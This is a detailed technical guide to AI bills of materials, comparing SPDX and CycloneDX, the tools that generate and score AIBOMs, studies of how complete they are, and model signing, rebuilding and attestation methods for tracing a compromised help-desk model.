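OWASP planned to release CycloneDX 2.0 in autumn 2026, with Ecma's approval expected in December. According to OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v2.0 coming soon*, the new version will record which tools an agent may call, where it needs human approval and what it does in practice. Existing files will still work, so a company gains little by waiting. SPDX 3.1, which Rajbahadur and colleagues describe as a release candidate, will also add fields for agents and fine-tuning history.

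### Where the G7 elements fit

The table matches some of the G7 elements to the nearest fields in the two specifications.

| G7 element | SPDX 3.0.1 | CycloneDX 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Model identifier | `software_packageUrl` | `purl` |
| Model hash | `verifiedUsing` | `hashes` |
| Model licence | Declared and concluded licence relationships | `licenses` |
| Model lineage | `descendantOf` relationship | `pedigree`, under `ancestors` |
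| Training properties | `ai_informationAboutTraining` (free text) | `approach` in the model card, plus properties |
| Dataset provenance | `originatedBy` and `dataset_dataCollectionProcess` (free text) | Supplier and pedigree of the data component |
| Generation context | `software_sbomType` | `lifecycles` in the metadata |
| System data flow | **No natural field** | `data` in a service's entry |
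| Uptime | **No natural field** | **No natural field** |

Unlike the G7 list, SPDX and CycloneDX both have a standard way to record which dataset trained which model. With either one, the company can trace the poisoned help-desk dataset to the GGUF file without inventing its own convention.

Neither format has a natural field for what an agent's tools allow it to do. Authors can put this information in free-form properties, as OWASP's *Extend CycloneDX* does with the name of an agent's model. People can read these entries, but software from another supplier will not be built to look for them.

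### What conversion loses

A company may have to convert its AIBOM because a customer's software accepts only the other format. Apparently no one has published a measurement of how much AI information survives the conversion. CRAForge's *Free EU CRA SBOM Validator*, a commercial service, advertises "lossless" conversion between CycloneDX 1.6 and both SPDX 3.0.1 and SPDX 2.3, but gives no test results. The claim is hard to believe for SPDX 2.3, which predates the AI and Dataset profiles. A converter could keep a model card's contents in SPDX 2.3 only as comments or attachments, which most programs would ignore.

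The specifications suggest that converting a file between even the newest versions of the two formats would probably lose some information. SPDX separates training data from test data, while the CycloneDX model card has one list for both. Suppose an attacker poisons a dataset that the fine-tuner used only for testing. The SPDX file shows that the weights are unaffected, but the company may not be able to tell this from the converted CycloneDX file.

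Conversion to SPDX has the opposite problem, because SPDX requires information that a CycloneDX file may not contain. The example dataset above has no licence, release time or download location, so a converter has to mark these as unknown, invent values or produce an invalid SPDX file. CycloneDX also has structured fields for ethical risks and their remedies, which would become free text in SPDX.

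A supplier's signature on the original file is also not valid for the converted one, because the two files differ. The company should therefore keep the original and check by hand that the converted file has the same hashes, ancestors and dataset links.

### How the SPDX profiles came about

The gaps in SPDX are partly deliberate. The working group began in 2021 and met online for an hour a week. By May 2024 it had held 82 meetings, attended by 92 people in total, and the paper's claim of over 90 contributors is based on that count. Only 20 of them attended more than six meetings, so a much smaller group probably did most of the work.

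The main dispute was over how much to record. Early drafts tried to cover every detail of an AI system, and practitioners objected that their organisations did not keep such records. The group considered 103 possible fields and kept those that were relevant, that SPDX could represent and that members agreed were necessary. For example, it created one field for known biases instead of listing every kind of bias.

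Outside comments led the group to simplify one part of the design and add structure to another. After discussions at a conference in Japan in 2022, the group decided that tracking the lineage of models and data separately would discourage people from using the standard, so it merged the two into the field for how a dataset was collected. This made the form easier to fill in but harder to search, which is why the typed relationships matter so much for tracing a compromise. After someone at a North American conference in 2023 asked whether software could query the fields for energy use and test metrics, the group replaced free text with structured values.

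The group left out how a system is configured and deployed because this information was too complex to capture, although the practitioners it interviewed wanted it. The profiles also leave out prompts and agents. The group designed the profiles for older kinds of machine learning and is now adapting them to systems built on large language models.

Rajbahadur and colleagues draw three lessons: show drafts early, put adoption ahead of completeness, and expect contributors to leave. The second lesson has the best support. They cite earlier research in which more than 60% of models and 70% of datasets on Hugging Face lacked a complete card, and they add that even the well-known image datasets ImageNet and CIFAR-10 do not fully disclose their sources. Compulsory fields for such information would often stay empty.

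Their evidence that the result works is mixed. They matched the fields to all 46 requirements they drew from eight studies, and to 13 of the 14 items that the EU AI Act requires for registering high-risk systems. But they did the matching themselves, and a free-text field can fit almost any requirement. A 2024 trial at a large multinational software company is more informative. The fields covered everything on the company's internal checklists, but automated tools could fill in only 40% of them for models made by others. SPDX can therefore record much more than a typical user can easily find out. Nobody in the trial used an AIBOM to respond to an incident.

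### Tools, standards and buyers

SPDX has the advantage of being an ISO standard, but the published edition, ISO/IEC 5962:2021, is SPDX 2.2.1, which has no AI profile. A buyer who asks for "the ISO standard" may therefore receive a file with no proper AI entries. ISO's new edition includes the AI and Dataset profiles but is still a draft. CycloneDX is not an ISO standard, but Ecma has approved the version with its AI features as ECMA-424.

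Tool support is harder to compare. OWASP CycloneDX counts more than 300 tools that use its format, up from more than 250 in October 2025, but this is its own figure and does not show how many handle models. SPDX tools may be slow to adopt version 3. In November 2026, *Generate a wolfBoot SBOM for Make, CMake, IAR, and Zephyr* (Ishikiriyama, 2026) announced SBOM support for wolfBoot, a program that starts up small devices. The SBOMs are written in CycloneDX 1.6, which can describe models, and SPDX 2.3, which has no AI profile. wolfBoot is only one product and contains no AI, but a company with similar tools could not use their SPDX output for an AIBOM.

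Official guidance gives buyers little reason to insist on either format. US federal guidance refers to both, according to Rajbahadur and colleagues, and the Cyber Resilience Act requires only a commonly used, machine-readable format. Customers may still have a preference, so a supplier should ask them before setting up its tools.

For the help-desk company, CycloneDX 1.7 is probably the better choice. It needs less text for the same facts, it has a place for the chat template and the data flow, and OWASP offers a generator that drafts an AIBOM from a model's Hugging Face page. SPDX 3.0.1 makes more sense for a company that already reviews licences in SPDX, or that trains its own models and needs to distinguish training data from test data. In either case, the company should generate a sample file with its tools and check that it lists the base model and the dataset, because a tool can support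 either format and still omit them.

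## Generating the inventory and checking how complete it is

Tools can draft much of an AIBOM automatically, but each draws on limited information. Some read a model's public page, some record training as it happens, and others search an application's code for signs of AI. The help-desk company did not train its model, so it needs one tool to read the model's page and another to scan the application's code. It will still have to add some entries by hand.

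### Reading a model's public page

The OWASP AIBOM Generator works from a model's Hugging Face page. Its developers presented it at a security conference in 2025 and handed it over to OWASP that December, according to OWASP's *Evolving AI Transparency* (2025). A user can enter the model's name on a website or run one command:

```
python3 -m src.cli example-uploader/helpdesk-gguf --output helpdesk.json
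```

OWASP's *AIBOM Generator* fetches a repository's metadata, model card and configuration files, records what it finds in a CycloneDX 1.6 file, and gives the file a completeness score out of 100. Its instructions also list two optional switches, one that uses AI to add metadata and one that summarises the model's description.

A research tool called ALOHA does much the same job, and D'Avino, Nocera and colleagues (2025), in *ALOHA*, describe each step:

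1. The tool requests the model's metadata and the text of its card from Hugging Face.
2. It copies each piece of information into the matching CycloneDX field.
3. If the metadata names any datasets, it requests their metadata too and creates an entry for each.
4. It combines the entries into one file.

Copying the model card's text is the hard part, because publishers seldom follow Hugging Face's template. Among the 10,000 most-downloaded models, 699 cards had the template's heading "Uses" and 1,189 had "Usage". D'Avino and colleagues manually matched each heading that occurred more than 20 times to a section of the template.

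They then tested ALOHA on 312 models, drawn at random from the 1,643 that had at least 100 downloads and 100 likes. It filled 60.74% of the expected fields. Licences appeared in 91% of the files, datasets in 28% and performance results in 13%. The test checked whether each field had content, not whether the content was correct.

A tool that reads model pages can miss a model's ancestry even when publishers have disclosed it. ALOHA fetches the metadata of each declared dataset but not that of the base model. It records the base model's name as a free-form property, so a program that looks for ancestors in CycloneDX's `pedigree` field will not find it. An AIBOM generated from the compressed model's page will also omit the help-desk dataset if the person who compressed the model did not copy the dataset's name from the fine-tuner's card. The company should therefore run the generator on the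 page of every ancestor it knows about and link the results itself. It also has to compute the hash of its own GGUF file, since a tool that reads the registry has no access to the company's server.

### Recording the training itself

A developer that trains its own models can collect better evidence than any public page provides. In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) built a training platform that writes the AIBOM itself, so nobody has to rely on the developer's account. The developer uploads a dataset, a starting model and the training settings, but cannot run code on the platform. A worker program trains the model in an isolated environment and records the software and settings. It then hashes all the inputs and outputs, writes a CycloneDX file and signs it.

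Generating the AIBOM added very little time to training in tests on one ordinary computer. It took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds, whether the training made five passes through the data or a hundred. That was about 3% of the shortest job and 0.2% of the longest, but even the longest job took less than four minutes. Computing a hash requires reading the whole file, so generating an AIBOM for a model with hundreds of gigabytes of weights and data would take much longer, although it might still be a small share of the total training time.

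This design makes the platform less flexible. It supports only TensorFlow, an older machine-learning framework, and only classification and regression on tables and images, so nobody could have used it to fine-tune the help-desk model. Vandendriessche and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. They considered looser designs but rejected those that would have allowed unrecorded steps.

The security evaluation covers types of attack and the defence against each. Hashes reveal whether someone swapped a dataset or model after training. A poisoned dataset in the correct format would pass, because the platform does not check what a model would learn from the data. The AIBOM would then accurately record how someone trained a harmful model, which would still help responders if they discovered the poisoning later. The platform cannot yet link one AIBOM to another, so the record omits the starting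 model's history.

Many developers already keep partial records in MLflow, a program that logs the settings and results of training runs. AIGen, a tool described by Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues (2026), in *AIGen*, turns those logs into an SPDX 3.0 file and has a language model write the descriptive fields. It works in five stages:

1. It reads a configuration file that lists the sources to use for each field, in order of preference.
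2. It loads a module for each source. The available ones cover MLflow, GitHub, Hugging Face and the data-science site Kaggle.
3. The modules collect the data. Settings and test results come straight from the logs, while a language model reads the code and documentation and writes fields such as the model's limitations. If one source returns nothing, the tool tries the next.
4. It writes the results in SPDX.
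5. It checks the file and logs any missing required fields, but does not stop because of them.

Pepe and colleagues added MLflow to the training scripts of eight open-source projects, then tried AIGen on them. They rated 59% of the 124 resulting fields as perfect and another 32% as good, with only minor omissions. The remaining 9%, about eleven fields, had large gaps or factual errors. The errors were concentrated in the text that the language model wrote, while the fields copied from logs were consistently perfect. The results are promising for a first trial, but the researchers graded their own tool, and a company with patchy logs would leave more for the language model to write.

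### Scanning code and containers

None of these tools can show the help-desk company what its application uses. For that, it needs a scanner that searches the source code or a container image (a packaged copy of an application with the software it needs to run). According to the documentation of Cisco's *AI BOM*, the scanner reads Python code, works out which library each function belongs to, and looks the function up in a catalogue of known AI components. It can optionally use a language model to extract model names. In a container image, it examines the application's folder or, if it can't find one, the installed Python packages. Cisco reports that a newer version covers eight programming languages and cloud environments, and lists prompts and passwords as well as models. The `snyk aibom` command in Snyk's *AI-BOM* also finds connections to tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP),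 a common standard for linking models to outside software.

Scanners can find AI that nobody reported, such as a call to a second hosted model that a developer added for a test and forgot. They are weaker at finding anything the code does not specify. If the assistant reads its model's name from a settings file on the server, a scan of the code may find LiteLLM but not the model. The scan will also miss the fine-tuning dataset, because the application never loads it. Trail of Bits' *Our response to the US Army's RFI on developing AIBOM tools* (2024) argues more broadly that static analysis, which examines files without running them, cannot capture some aspects of how a model was trained and is used.

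The closest evidence on accuracy comes from studies of ordinary SBOM tools, which have a simpler task. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) compared their output with a reference list of Python packages. The tools were moderately accurate at finding packages and generally poor at filling in details such as the supplier and licence. No single tool was best at everything. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) tested four SBOM tools on Python, Java and JavaScript projects and found that a different tool had the most accurate licence information for each language.

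### What 97,940 generated inventories contained

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used the OWASP generator to measure how much of an AIBOM they could fill in from public information. They collected 2,942,466 model records from Hugging Face and generated an AIBOM for each of the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, about 3% of the total. About 84% of the selected models generate text.

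The average completeness score was 54.31 out of 100, and the highest was 68.7. Almost every file identified the model, but far fewer included information about how the model was made or should be used.

| Information | Share of AIBOMs |
|---|---|
| Name, version and package URL | 100% |
| Description, including placeholders | 99.99% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Link to a code repository | 58.70% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
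| Training settings (hyperparameters) | 25.40% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Research paper | 13.50% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Meaningful description | 0.22% |
| Intended use | 0% |

The dataset figure would probably be far lower for Hugging Face as a whole. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the metadata of 1,922,385 models regardless of popularity and found that only 7.1% declared a training dataset and only 29.6% named a base model.

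The completeness score looks like a percentage but does not behave like one. The generator sorts fields into five categories, each with a fixed number of points. It calculates the share of fields present in each category, multiplies that share by the category's points, and adds up the results:

score = P × Σ (fields present ÷ total fields × points for the category)

P is a penalty factor that reduces the total by 10% if two or three critical fields are missing, and by 20% if four or more are missing. It reduces the total by another 5% if five or more fields of the next rank, "important", are missing.

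Erfan and colleagues report the average coverage of each category. The calculation below uses those averages but does not appear in their paper.

| Category | Average coverage | Available points | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 100% | 20 | 20.00 |
| Metadata | 40% | 20 | 8.00 |
| Basic component details | 81.75% | 20 | 16.35 |
| Model card | 19.51% | 30 | 5.85 |
| External references | 68.02% | 10 | 6.80 |
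| Subtotal | | 100 | 57.0 |

Subtracting 5% from 57.0 gives about 54.2, close to the reported average of 54.31. The typical file therefore seems to have lost 5% for missing important fields and nothing for missing critical ones. The small difference would be explained if roughly one file in twenty did not receive the penalty.

The same arithmetic explains the lowest score. Combining the lowest coverage observed in each category gives 49.1 points, or 46.6 after the penalty, which is the minimum that Erfan and colleagues report. A model whose publisher has disclosed almost nothing still scores 46.6. Twenty of the points come from format details that the generator writes itself, such as the CycloneDX version and the file's serial number. The average model scores less than eight points above the minimum, so calling its AIBOM "54% complete" would overstate its completeness.

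A high score also doesn't show that an AIBOM will help in an incident. Erfan and colleagues don't report whether the AIBOMs include a file hash or the base model, although responders need both to trace a compromised model. Many of the 269 AIBOMs with the top score are for compressed GGUF versions of well-known models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

Listing both a research paper and a dataset does seem to be a sign of a careful publisher. Of the files that listed both, 49% also described the model's limitations, compared with 7% of those that listed neither. But among the files with both, those without a licence were more than twice as likely to describe limitations as those with one (84% against 37%). A reviewer should therefore not treat a missing licence as a sign that the rest of the card is poor.

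### Missing from the page, or missed by the tool

All 97,940 files lacked seven model-card fields, including intended use, ethical considerations, test metrics and information about training, although publishers do sometimes provide this information.

D'Avino and colleagues counted the headings in the cards of the 10,000 most-downloaded models. "Intended uses & limitations" appeared 587 times, "intended use" 343 times and "training procedure" 1,129 times. The later study must have included many of the same models, since its only threshold was 100 downloads. ALOHA also found test results for 13% of its sample and some account of the model's uses for 25%. The second figure may be too high, because a section called "Usage" often contains only sample code, but some cards do describe the model's uses.

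The OWASP generator's extraction failures therefore at least partly explain the zeros in the larger study. The same probably applies to descriptions. ALOHA found one for 43% of its sample, while Erfan and colleagues found a meaningful one in only 211 files, though the generator's optional summaries might have changed that result. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction logic may affect which fields appear, but much of their advice is for publishers to write better cards.

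Publishers are responsible for much of the missing information. D'Avino and colleagues checked why ALOHA had left fields empty and found that the card lacked the information in 77.62% of cases. In 21.56%, the information was in a section that the tool had not matched to the field, and in the remaining 0.82%, the publisher had restricted access to the card. Better extraction could therefore have filled about a fifth of the gaps overall, and more than two thirds of the gaps in descriptions.

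When a generated AIBOM has an empty field, the company should check the model card before contacting the publisher. Reading one card takes a few minutes, which is reasonable for the handful of models behind the assistant but not for a company with thousands of models.

### Filled fields that are not true

A filled field can be worse than an empty one, because nobody looks for information that seems to be there already. The simplest case is a default value. *Improve CycloneDX AIBOM Output Quality and Ensure Model Component Type*, ptomanRH's suggestion to the developers of another AIBOM generator, quotes code that writes "No description available" when a model has no description, which at least shows that the information is missing. But if the model's purpose is missing, the same code writes "text-to-speech". An AIBOM could therefore describe the help-desk model as one that reads text aloud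 and still pass validation.

The OWASP generator may also supply some values itself. According to Li's *Introduction to SBOM, AIBOM and Their Tools* (2025), an earlier version sometimes inferred a model's purpose from its other characteristics and inserted fallback values to keep the file's structure intact. Li's notes are an AI translation and so a weak source, but they would help explain why 99.99% of the files in the large study include a purpose.

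Other values are accurate copies of unreliable statements, such as the self-reported licence labels that *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) examines. These labels usually come without a licence file. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* found none in 93.4% of the 6,664 models and 96.5% of the datasets it checked.

Statistical predictions are a third source of false values. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) describes a program that predicts licences for models that lack them. Its dataset had 128,157 models with a known licence and 188,976 without, and the method combines the declared and predicted licences into one "metadata-complete" set. Such a set may be reasonable for studying broad trends, but it would be dangerous in an AIBOM because about 60% of the licences would be guesses about permissions that nobody had granted.

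Language models add their own errors, which are harder to spot because the text is fluent and specific. Pepe and colleagues found that AIGen's language model sometimes invented information. It also lost track of context because the tool splits long files into overlapping pieces, which the model reads one at a time. If a repository contains several models, the language model can describe the wrong one. AIGen has a setting for naming the intended model to reduce this risk.

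The limitations field was especially difficult because the code and documentation often did not contain the answer. AIGen used a small 2025 model for these tests, and current models would probably make fewer mistakes, but even a model that read everything correctly could not report a weakness that nobody wrote down. The tool's order of preference makes this worse, because a company can configure it to use the language model wherever the logs are empty, which is where there is the least evidence. AIGen handles licences more safely, writing "NoAssertion", the SPDX term for making no claim, when their status is unclear.

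Citations in CycloneDX 1.7 record the source of a value and could prevent much of this confusion, but the OWASP generator writes version 1.6, which lacks them. People can also introduce errors. JFrog's *Understanding ML-BOM in AI Catalog* describes a commercial product that collects some fields automatically and lets users edit others, so a reader of the exported file should check which fields users can edit.

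### Checking an inventory from a supplier

Most users cannot verify that an AIBOM matches what the developer shipped, according to Red Hat Research Quarterly. Automatic scoring does not solve this. The AI-readiness profile in *SBOM Quality Scorer*, for example, checks only that model-card fields are not empty. This helps find gaps quickly, but a reviewer can go further with the following checks, most of which need only the AIBOM, the delivered files and access to the registry.

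1. Validate the file against its format's schema. A failure means other software may not be able to read it.
2. Compute the hash of each delivered model file and compare it with the AIBOM. If the AIBOM has no hash, or gives one for the original model instead of the compressed version, ask for a correction.
3. Search for "unknown", "other", "NOASSERTION" and "No description available", and count those fields as empty. Then compare the stated purpose with what the model does. If the supplier has sent AIBOMs for several models, look for sentences that are identical in all of them.
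4. Open every package URL at the recorded version. Check that the page exists, that it names the same base model, and that the licence is compatible with the parent's.
5. Read the cards of the model's ancestors and list the datasets they declare. Any that the AIBOM omits are gaps that the supplier could have filled.
6. Install the software in a clean environment, have the package manager list everything it installed, and compare the two lists.
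7. Ask which tool generated the file, with which settings, and which fields a person or a language model wrote. Pick several of those fields and ask for the document that supports each one.

*Beyond Compliance* provides a method for the sixth check, measuring the share of listed packages that are present (precision), the share of present packages that are listed (recall), and how many version numbers match exactly. Low recall is the more serious problem for incident response, because a search of the inventory will miss a compromised package that isn't listed. However, a package manager's list is an incomplete reference for an AI system. *Poking Around in the Dark* (2026) warns that this method counts only what package managers track, which excludes a GGUF file that a script downloads when the application starts.

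*Poking Around in the Dark* instead uses test projects with known contents, and a buyer can do the same. The help-desk company could build a small application with one package, one compressed model and one declared dataset, and ask the supplier to run its generator on it. If the resulting AIBOM leaves out the dataset, the supplier's real inventories probably leave out datasets too.

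## Verifying where a model came from

A supplier's AIBOM can be complete and still describe a different model from the one on the server, or an invented ancestry. The help-desk company needs evidence that connects the AIBOM to the model file, and the file to the people and data that produced it. The table lists the main kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest. An attestation is a signed statement about how someone made a component.

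| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Matching hash | The file is identical to the one that somebody hashed earlier | Who made it, and how |
| Signature | The holder of a particular key or account vouched for the file | Whether the signer's account of its origin is true |
| Build attestation | The signer stated that certain steps turned certain inputs into the file | Whether the steps happened as stated |
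| Hardware-backed attestation | A processor recorded which code ran on which data | Whether the code or data was harmful |

### Pinning the file

A hash is useful only if the company compares it with a value from a trusted source. An attacker who takes over the uploader's Hugging Face account can replace both the model and the hash on its page. The company should therefore compute the hash when it first reviews the model and record it in its own AIBOM.

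The company should also pin the download to the revision it reviewed, because a command that names only the repository fetches the newest version, which may be different. The commands below fetch that revision and compare the file's hash with the one recorded in `approved.sha256`.

```
hf download example-uploader/helpdesk-gguf helpdesk-q4.gguf \
  --revision a1b2c3d4a1b2c3d4a1b2c3d4a1b2c3d4a1b2c3d4 \
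  --local-dir .
sha256sum --check approved.sha256
```

The revision has to be the full commit hash. A branch name such as `main` does not pin the model to one version, because the repository's owner can add new files to the branch at any time.

For LiteLLM and other Python packages, the equivalent is `pip install --require-hashes -r requirements.txt`. The installer then rejects any package, including an indirect dependency, whose hash is not in the requirements file. But security fixes don't arrive automatically, so someone has to review new versions and update the pins.

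### How model signing works

Pinning keeps the company on the file it first chose. It doesn't identify who produced that file, but a signature does. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a common format for signing models in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Publishers often use the format with Sigstore, a set of open tools and services for signing software.

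1. The publisher runs the signing tool on the model's folder. The tool computes a hash of every file and lists the file paths and hashes in a manifest.
2. The tool signs the manifest. The publisher can use a private key or a company certificate. With Sigstore, the publisher instead logs in through an account such as Google or GitHub and receives a short-lived certificate tied to that identity.
3. Sigstore records the signing in a public transparency log, which accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change or remove old ones.
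4. The tool saves the signature and the certificate in a separate file, so the model's own files stay the same.
5. Before loading the model, the user runs the verification command. It checks the signature, the signer's identity and the proof that the log contains the entry. It then hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

The manifest covers the whole folder, not just the weights, so verification fails if someone changes a chat template stored in a separate file. It doesn't cover files that the publisher told the tool to ignore.

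If the uploader of the help-desk model had signed it, the company could check the signature with a command like this one, based on the documentation of Red Hat's *rh model signing*:

```
model_signing verify helpdesk-gguf \
  --signature model.sig \
  --identity uploader@example.com \
  --identity-provider "$PROVIDER"
```

Anyone with a Google account can produce a valid Sigstore signature, so a company checking a model must know beforehand which identity to expect, and should get that name from somewhere other than the model's download page. Ordinary certificates have the same problem. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download NVIDIA's public certificate from the same service that supplies its models. An attacker who controlled the service could replace both the model and the certificate, so a careful user would save the certificate once and reuse it.

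The transparency log helps mainly if publishers read it. If an attacker signs a model with a stolen identity, the log will contain an entry that the real owner didn't make. Red Hat advises signers to monitor the log for such entries.

Users also have to decide when to verify. Google (2025) recommends signing a model during training and verifying it at every later step, including upload, deployment and use as a base for further training. In practice, users often have to verify manually. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the company's packaged model servers automatically compare downloaded files with known checksums, but checking the signature is a separate procedure with half a dozen steps.

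### Who signs models now

Large publishers have started signing their models, but the accounts that supplied the help-desk model probably have not. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, and it describes signing the whole catalogue as an eventual goal. IBM signs every version of its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face, although IBM's *Signature verification* still calls the feature experimental and warns of breaking changes.

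OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes a prototype in which Google's Kaggle signs each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's account as the identity. This method would reach smaller publishers because they don't have to do anything new. However, the signature shows only which account uploaded the model, so an intruder with the account's password would get a valid signature too.

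Automatic signing is promising because few people sign voluntarily. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) compared Hugging Face with two software registries and a container image registry. It found that mandatory signing increased the number of signatures and that dedicated tools improved their quality. The main difficulty was getting maintainers to start signing, since those who did tended to continue.

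### Compressed copies and rebuilding

Even if the base model's developer signs its release, the signature doesn't cover the compressed file on the company's server. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) studies this gap. The person who compressed the model could sign the GGUF file, but that signature would be just as valid if they had altered the weights first.

Independent volunteers can rebuild ordinary software from its source code and check that the result matches the published file exactly. More than 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a Linux system, pass such tests. Liu and Tsai examined whether people could do the same for compressed models. They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and excluded two that contained no weights. None of the remaining 198 recorded everything someone would need to rebuild the model.

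That zero makes the situation look worse than it is. GGUF has no field for the compiler settings and hardware used, so no file could have passed that part of the test. Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four well-documented repositories. The published descriptions were enough to reproduce only one of them. Two missing details explained most of the failures:

- The uploader had kept some parts of the model at higher precision than the file's label implied.
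- Compilers differ in how they round when a calculation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Some round once and others twice, which can change the stored weights.

With both details supplied, seven of the eight files matched exactly on x86 processors and five on Arm processors. The one file that failed on x86 was made with an older release of llama.cpp. A compiler option removes the rounding difference, and in a test on one model it worsened the score for predicting text by 0.06%, within the margin of error. The option was still not the default in September 2026.

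Compression can also use calibration statistics that indicate which weights matter most when the model reads sample text. Liu and Tsai recomputed these statistics from the same text and got slightly different values, which changed 141 of the model's 335 arrays of weights. An uploader who wants others to check the compression therefore has to publish the exact statistics file.

An attacker could exploit a check that accepts a rebuilt file when it is almost identical to the uploaded one. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the statistical checks that Liu and Tsai tried could miss about two million small, randomly placed changes. A targeted attack needed far fewer. They slightly changed the numbers that represent one word, which made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their checks detected the change. Only an exact match rules out such changes, but the original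 may itself be malicious, because a match shows only that the uploader compressed it faithfully.

### Why retraining is not a practical check

Rebuilding a compressed file starts from the finished weights, but rebuilding the weights themselves would mean repeating the training, which seldom gives an identical result. Training starts from random numbers and reads the data in a shuffled order, so a rebuilder needs the same random seeds as well as the same data and code. Computers also round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. Graphics processors split large sums into many parts and may combine them in a different order each time, and any tiny difference this causes in one training step affects every later step.

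Developers can make small training runs repeatable by fixing the seeds, software and hardware. To repeat the training of a large language model, an outsider would also need the complete training data and a very large budget. Even then, a mismatch between the retrained model and the original would prove little, because honest retraining could have caused it.

A high reproducibility figure for a small system is therefore weak evidence about language models. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) extdoes CycloneDX with hashes of the model, its container and its outputs, and reports "98.7% reproducibility fidelity". The main test re-ran a cancer-prediction workflow in a simulated research environment. The model was built with XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees and is far easier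 to re-run than a language model. The hashes could still help a research group show which model produced a given result.

### Recording the training as it happens

Outsiders can rarely repeat a model's training, so the evidence of its origin has to come from the original run. Two frameworks designed for ordinary software provide a structure for that evidence.

In-toto collects a signed record of each step in a process. A separate document, called a layout, names who may perform each step. For the help-desk model, a layout could require signatures from the fine-tuner and the person who compressed the result. It could also require the hash of the compression step's input to match the hash of the fine-tuner's output. The check would then fail if someone substituted a different model between the two steps.

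SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines increasingly strict requirements for build systems and a format for recording how they made a file. Liu and Tsai note that the format already has places for the details that compressed models lack, although it doesn't require them. The partial record below uses invented values to show how the uploader could fill them in.

```json
{
  "buildDefinition": {
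    "buildType": "urn:example:quantize",
    "externalParameters": {
      "quantType": "Q4_K_M",
      "llamaCppRelease": "b10448",
      "architecture": "x86_64",
      "compilerFlags": "-ffp-contract=off"
    },
    "resolvedDependencies": [
      { "name": "helpdesk-f16.gguf",
        "digest": { "sha256": "1111111111111111111111111111111111111111111111111111111111111111" } },
      { "name": "calibration-statistics.gguf",
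        "digest": { "sha256": "2222222222222222222222222222222222222222222222222222222222222222" } },
      { "name": "precision-by-tensor.txt",
        "digest": { "sha256": "3333333333333333333333333333333333333333333333333333333333333333" } }
    ]
  },
  "runDetails": {
    "builder": { "id": "urn:example:uploader-workstation" }
  }
}
```

The company then needs to know what a normal record looks like. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) lists SLSA's three options: accept the first record and look for later changes, use expectations the producer publishes, or keep the expectations with the source code. The first is the easiest for a small company. If the uploader's next file came from a different build system, the company would investigate before using it. This option gives no protection if the first record was false.

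A record like this is only as reliable as whoever signs it. The uploader could write the JSON above by hand and sign it without having compressed anything. AIBoMGen, the training platform built by Vandendriessche and colleagues, avoids this by producing and signing the in-toto record itself. Users then have to trust the platform, which signs everything with a single key. Anyone who stole that key or broke out of the training container could produce false records.

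### Signed claims across several organisations

No single platform has a record of every stage of the help-desk model's history. TAIBOM, proposed by Safronov and colleagues, lets each organisation sign claims about its own datasets, code or weights. The claims identify other components by hash, so a reader can follow them from the running system back to the training data. If the training software turns out to have a flaw, the reader can also use these links to find the models produced with it.

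TAIBOM improves on CycloneDX and SPDX by requiring signatures. Safronov and colleagues present it as an improvement partly because it connects datasets to models, but both formats can already record that connection, as the earlier help-desk examples do. The paper compares features and gives no measurements of speed or accuracy. It lists detecting poisoned data as a use, but matching hashes can reveal only changes made after somebody signed the dataset.

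The design has no procedure yet for withdrawing claims, which Safronov and colleagues leave to future work. If the help-desk dataset proves to be poisoned, somebody has to cancel the claims about it and about everything trained on it.

Very large datasets are another difficulty. Safronov and colleagues suggest signing hashes of a sample of the data instead of all of it. Liu and Tsai use a standard formula for the chance that random checks will find tampering:

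chance of detection = 1 − C(N − m, k) ÷ C(N, k)

N is the number of blocks, m is the number that the attacker changed, k is the number checked, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If the company checks 10,000 blocks of a million-block dataset and the attacker changed 100, the chance of finding at least one changed block is about 63%. If the attacker changed only one, the chance is 1%. Sampling therefore works well for finding widespread damage but is likely to miss a few planted examples.

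### Evidence from the hardware

Hardware can reduce the need to trust whoever runs the training. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine and signs a statement of which software it loaded. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, use one made by Intel to record a model's history:

1. Software next to the training program hashes each dataset and model that goes in, and compares the hashes with known good values in a transparency log.
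2. The training program runs inside the protected environment, which measures the firmware and software.
3. At the end, the software hashes the results and signs the whole record with a key created inside the environment.
4. The record includes the hashes of the earlier records for its inputs, so each stage is linked to the one before.

In preliminary tests, this made training less than 8% slower. The tests involved fine-tuning BERT, a small, older language model, and another small model that ranks search results. Large models are trained mainly on graphics processors, and Spoczynski and colleagues acknowledge that attestation for these processors was still a gap in early 2025. The overhead for training a current large model could therefore be quite different.

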